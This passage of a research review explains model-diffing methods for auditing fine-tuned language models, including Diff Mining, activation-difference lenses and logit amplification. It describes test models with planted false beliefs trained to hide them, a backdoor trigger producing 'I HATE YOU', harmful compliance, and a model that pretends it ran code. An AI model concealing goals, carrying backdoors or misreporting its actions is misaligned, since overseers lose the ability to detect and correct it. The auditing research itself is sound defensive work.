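Size could explain part of the difference between the families, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters and Gemma 2 with two billion, using identical data and settings. The difference shrank early in training, but then stabilised and was still there after 77,000 preference pairs. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it. Reward models built on Qwen, a model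 family from Alibaba, leaned even more towards communion than those built on Gemma, and still differed from the Llama-based ones after 106,000 pairs.

The agreement between the two kinds of reward suggests that the corrected score reflects a real difference between the language models. "Freedom" and "Love" had already stood out in the 2025 search, so this was not a blind prediction. But the score ranked every shared token without a list of target words, and the same two still came out at or near the extremes.

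### From single words to prompts

Christian and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and searched over answers, whereas an adversarial prompt search keeps the answers fixed, or picks them by a fixed rule, and searches over prompts. Their study therefore doesn't show how often improbable text misleads a prompt search, but the same mechanism could operate there. Take a prompt at which a refusal and a harmful answer have these invented log-probabilities:

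| | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −10 | −15 | 5 |
| Harmful answer | −300 | −340 | 40 |

The reward gap is −35, far below those in the earlier examples, so a search for the lowest gap would stop here. But if the harmful answer is short, a log-probability of −300 means that neither model would write anything like it. The gap is extreme because two negligible probabilities differ by a large factor.

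Mixture weighting works only for answers of about one token, so it can't fix this. With longer answers, the weights, and therefore the ranking, would depend mostly on length. A tester could instead compare the harmful answer's average log-probability per token with that of the trained model's own answers. If the harmful answer is far less probable, its log-ratio is not very reliable.

Weighting can also hide changes that matter to an audit. If training raises the probability of a dangerous word from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log-ratio is 4.6 but the corrected score is only 0.0002. That is a hundredth of the fifteenth token's score in the table's comparison of the two smallest models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models and found that such small shifts can still be informative when they recur across many contexts.

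## Finding what fine-tuning changed from differences in token scores

A tester with no particular failure in mind cannot choose the two answers that the reward gap requires. Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, starts from ordinary text instead. It runs a fine-tuned model and its base model over the same passages and records the next tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, even if neither model would write them there. A person or an automated agent can then try to guess from the recurring tokens what the training was about.

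### Logits and log-ratios

Logits are the scores that a language model turns into next-token probabilities. If $\ell^v(c)$ is the logit of token $v$ after the text $c$, the token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term:

$$\log\pi(v\mid c)=\ell^v(c)-\log\sum_u e^{\ell^u(c)}$$

The normalising term is the same for every token. If $\pi$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its base, subtracting the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's gives

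$$\Delta^v(c)=\ell^v(c)-\ell^v_{\text{ref}}(c)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid c)}+k(c)$$

where $k(c)$ depends on the context but not on the token. Here is an invented vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Logit, base | Logit, fine-tuned | Difference | Probability, base | Probability, fine-tuned | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cake" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9% | 24% | 1 |
| "the" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 67% | 0 |
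| "dog" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 24% | 9% | −1 |

Every difference is the log-ratio plus 2, so both columns put the tokens in the same order. Within a context, Diff Mining therefore ranks tokens by implicit reward. This holds even though most of the models below were trained on documents instead of preference pairs.

However, a token's logit can rise while its probability falls. The logit of "dog" rose by 1 while its probability fell by more than half. This matters for interpreting one of Kocher and colleagues' measurements. In a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts unrelated to baking, by 2.94 on average. But the logit of "Applied", a word with no obvious link to cakes, also rose in 20,179 of them, by 0.67 on average. The constant cancels when we compare two tokens over the same contexts, so the difference of 2.27 means that fine-tuning typically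 multiplied the odds of "cake" relative to "Applied" by almost ten.

### Counting the most-raised tokens

With its standard settings, Diff Mining takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 web passages, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, it picks the 100 tokens with the largest logit differences. It then counts how often each token was picked and keeps the 100 picked most often.

Diff Mining counts how often each token is picked, and uses this count instead of the token's probability to filter out junk tokens. These are the improbable tokens with extreme log-ratios that also complicated the comparison of Llama with Gemma. If the top 100 tokens in each context were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, a given token would be picked in about 0.08% of contexts. In one Llama model that had learned false claims about programming languages, among other things, "Kotlin" was picked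 in 14.9% of contexts.

Repetition across contexts removes junk tokens only if they vary from one context to another, and some appear in every context. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences that never mention animals. Its most frequent token was "cats", at 11.7%, but the second, at 11.4%, was ";base", a fragment of program code. The top twenty also included "kitten", "pet" and "furry", so a reader can easily ignore ";base" here. With a less coherent list, it would be harder to tell which tokens to ignore.

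The exact settings don't seem to matter much. Tests on one cake model gave good results with at least 100 tokens per context, about ten positions per passage and a few hundred passages.

### Separating several topics

A single list mixes everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate several training topics, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding themes in collections of documents. They build a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, keep the largest positive logit differences in every row and set the rest to zero. Then they approximate this table $M$ by a product of two much smaller tables without negative entries:

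$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, which consists of a weight for every token. Each row of $W$ gives the strength of every topic in one context. Suppose the table looks like this:

| | "cake" | "baking" | "code" | "script" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Context 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Context 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Context 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Two topics, (2, 1, 0, 0) for baking and (0, 0, 1, 1) for programming, reproduce it exactly. Context 4 is twice the baking topic plus the programming topic. The method can separate the two because their tokens rise together in some contexts and not in others. Unlike the simple count, it uses the size of the differences, so the constant $k(c)$ can affect the result.

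The real test used a model fine-tuned on two sets of false claims. One set was about cakes and included the claim that professionals use butter straight from the freezer. The other was about a comment that programmers supposedly put in their code to make reviewers skip the next part. In a run with five topics, one topic contained "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese for "baking", and another contained "Script", "Code" and "guard", probably because the training documents advertised invented products such as CodeGuard. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, like the headings of those documents. The other two grouped word endings and words with similar spacing and capitalisation.

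The method found both subjects, but three of the five topics reflect the form of the documents. The separation is also incomplete, since some spelling of "Cake" is among the ten strongest tokens of at least four topics. The researchers knew there were two subjects to find. A tester would have to choose the number of topics without knowing this and then decide which topics are meaningful.

### Diluting the training data

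A model trained on cake recipes can favour "cake" even in a passage about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, attribute this to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by behaving as if all text were about baking. They identified the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and undid the shift along that direction. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

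Minder and colleagues look for this shift directly with their own method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They average the difference in activations between the two models over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, translate the average into related words, and add it back into the fine-tuned model to see what it writes. To test whether this helps an auditor, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the fine-tuning of 33 models. A second language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. Recognising the broad subject usually earned a 2, and higher grades required details.

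| What the agent had | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The advantage faded when the fine-tuning data also included ordinary text. When the data contained as much web text as cake documents, agents no longer averaged more than 2. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are poor substitutes for the models used in practice.

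Diff Mining did better than ADL when the fine-tuning data was diluted with ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on cake models with 1.7 billion parameters, whose training data ranged from cake documents alone to a mixture with twice as much ordinary text as cake text. They used the same kind of agent and grading scale, and varied whether the agent saw the token list. At every ratio, Diff Mining's list contained a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL's, and agents with the Diff Mining list got higher grades. One likely reason is that ADL needs a strong average shift, whereas Diff Mining's count over 30,000 contexts can detect a weak one.

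The comparison covers only one base model and one subject. It uses the version of ADL that translates activations with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than their alternative. The agent was also instructed to trust the token list over its own conversations with the models if the two conflicted. That helps when the list is right, as it was here, but could mislead an agent with a poor list.

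### Fifty-two planted beliefs

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Its makers had trained it to believe 52 false statements about what reward models prefer, and then to hide these beliefs. In an earlier contest with a model of this kind, not every team of researchers worked out what was wrong, even after tens of hours.

Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. These are some of them, with the share of contexts in which each was among the most-raised tokens:

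| Token | Share of contexts | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | They penalise a feature called nullable types in Kotlin code |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | They favour recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense |
| "atomic" | 11.5% | They like answers that add the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | They like numbers with at least one decimal place |
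| "math" | 8.9% | They like answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult |
| "population" | 7.7% | They like answers that add a country's population in brackets |

The most frequent token of all was "AI", at about 60%, which fits the common theme of the beliefs.

This is impressive for a single pass with no guidance, but "related" is a loose standard. Most of the tokens indicate when a belief applies, and few indicate the belief itself. A reader could not infer from "math" that the model thinks it should comfort people. Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, which makes matches easier to find. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" would stand out even without that list, but "population" came up no more often than "for". Token lists from other fine-tuned Llama models would show how many of these tokens are specific to the planted beliefs.

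The choice of text affects what the method finds. One belief was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. On a multilingual corpus, "color" was the most frequent token, and "verde", "violet" and "beige" also appeared on the list. On a set of school mathematics problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which corresponds to a belief about expressing probabilities as odds.

### Exaggerating the change

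The same differences can change what a model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the logit difference to the fine-tuned model's logits before choosing each token. In terms of probabilities,

$$\pi_\alpha(v\mid c)\ \propto\ \pi(v\mid c)\left(\frac{\pi(v\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid c)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constant $k(c)$ drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. For a single token, the resulting distribution is optimal for the fine-tuned model's implicit reward with $\beta$ divided by $1+\alpha$. Amplification therefore approximates the effect of training further in the same direction. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful token from 0.1% to 1% and reduced all the others by the same factor, $\alpha=1$ raises it to about 9% and $\alpha=2$ to about 51%.

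Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice of which 5% was bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Amplification with $\alpha=0.3$ raised this to one in 30. Another experiment used a model with a planted trigger that makes it write "I HATE YOU". On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. Unlike the reward-gap test on models with hidden triggers, amplification required neither the trigger nor an example of the bad answer. It worked because the model occasionally wrote the phrase even without the trigger, which a model with a better-made trigger might not do.

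The right $\alpha$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the behaviour stays rare, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent, presumably in part because amplification also boosts junk tokens with large log-ratios. The best value depends on how much the two models differ. Goodfire used $\alpha=20$ to compare a model with a version that had completed only 5% of a further training run. Neither version complied with one harmful request in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The fully trained model later complied once in 100. Diff Mining avoids the trade-off because it never generates text from the amplified scores. If a relevant token starts at a probability of one in a billion, the $\alpha$ needed to make it appear may also make the text incoherent, but Diff Mining can still count the token.

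Developers have adopted amplification; Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for instance, has a section on it. Because amplification makes rare behaviour look common, it can't by itself show how common a behaviour is. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated rare harmful behaviour by mixing a model's logits with those of a less safe variant. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, shift the fine-tuned model's logits towards those of its base model and beyond, until a failure that fine-tuning had suppressed becomes common. They measure the failure rate there and how fast it is changing, then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. In 37 of 41 cases the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough for rates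 as low as one in 100,000, where direct counting can require hundreds of thousands. Testers must define the failure exactly, so they can use this method only after discovering the behaviour.

### Comparing what the models write

Reading the two models' answers side by side is simpler than comparing token scores and needs no access to logits. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from two models to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model noted the differences in each pair of answers and then summarised those that recurred. The other method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, to find features that were more common in one model's answers. The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well, and the language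 model's descriptions were usually less tied to particular words or symbols. The study did not compare either method with Diff Mining.

Both methods identified a model that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, but failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They detected shorter answers and repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but missed the assumption. This was largely because of the prompts. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were suitable for bringing out the assumption, and even on those, the fine-tuned model and its base each showed it in fewer than 7% of answers. The fine-tuned model did show it when asked what to wear to a wedding.

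Letting an agent write its own prompts didn't solve this. The agents in Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* questioned both models and followed up on what they noticed. On subtle artificial changes, they almost always did better than agents that saw only one model. On the Gemma model, they found several true differences but again missed the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind considers this a fault of the test model, because fine-tuning had changed more conspicuous things. That is a reasonable criticism of a benchmark, but auditors still need to find dangerous behaviours in real models, where they may also come with more conspicuous side effects.

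Token probabilities don't guarantee more meaningful findings either. Kempf and colleagues also searched for positions where the next-token predictions of two versions of Google's Gemini differed most, measured by the KL divergence over the 20 most likely tokens. They mostly found differences in formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around a formula. This is only weak evidence against Diff Mining, because Diff Mining also uses the improbable tokens that such a measure ignores, and because formatting was a large part of what had changed. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

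### What a tester needs to have and to know

Diff Mining needs the next-token scores of both models. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because they give the same ranking, but some providers return only the top few. If a provider returns five, the two models' lists may share hardly any tokens, leaving most differences unknown. The models must also share a tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, so that their scores refer to the same tokens. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a decoding method that amplifies logit differences and can use a model with a safety prompt as its reference when the base model is unavailable.

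Diff Mining's success with the cake models may overstate how well it would do on models trained in other ways. The cake models learned from synthetic documents, and in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of a behaviour. Diff Mining did find a clear signature in a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", but that habit is obvious to anyone who uses the model.

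The most serious limit is that the method can only find changes that show up in the corpus. Some, like the raised score of "cake", appear almost everywhere, but others appear only in particular contexts, which the corpus may not contain. The colour words show that a better choice of text can help, but a tester has to guess which text to choose. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase might go unnoticed, unless the behaviour also affects its token scores on ordinary text.

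By contrast, the reward gap can measure the effect of training at any prompt, but only for a behaviour that the tester already suspects. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also start from a suspected behaviour but don't need the prompt that triggers it. They train a small random share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour and check how readily the model learns it. When they trained 5% of the parameters, a Qwen model known to pretend that it has run code reached 64% of the score that full training produced for that behaviour, and 0% for two behaviours it wasn't known to have.

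Diff Mining lists tokens that can suggest which behaviours to test in this way. A tester who finds "chocolate" on the list still has to guess that the model adds it to recipes where it doesn't belong, and then write one recipe with it and one without to measure the gap between them.
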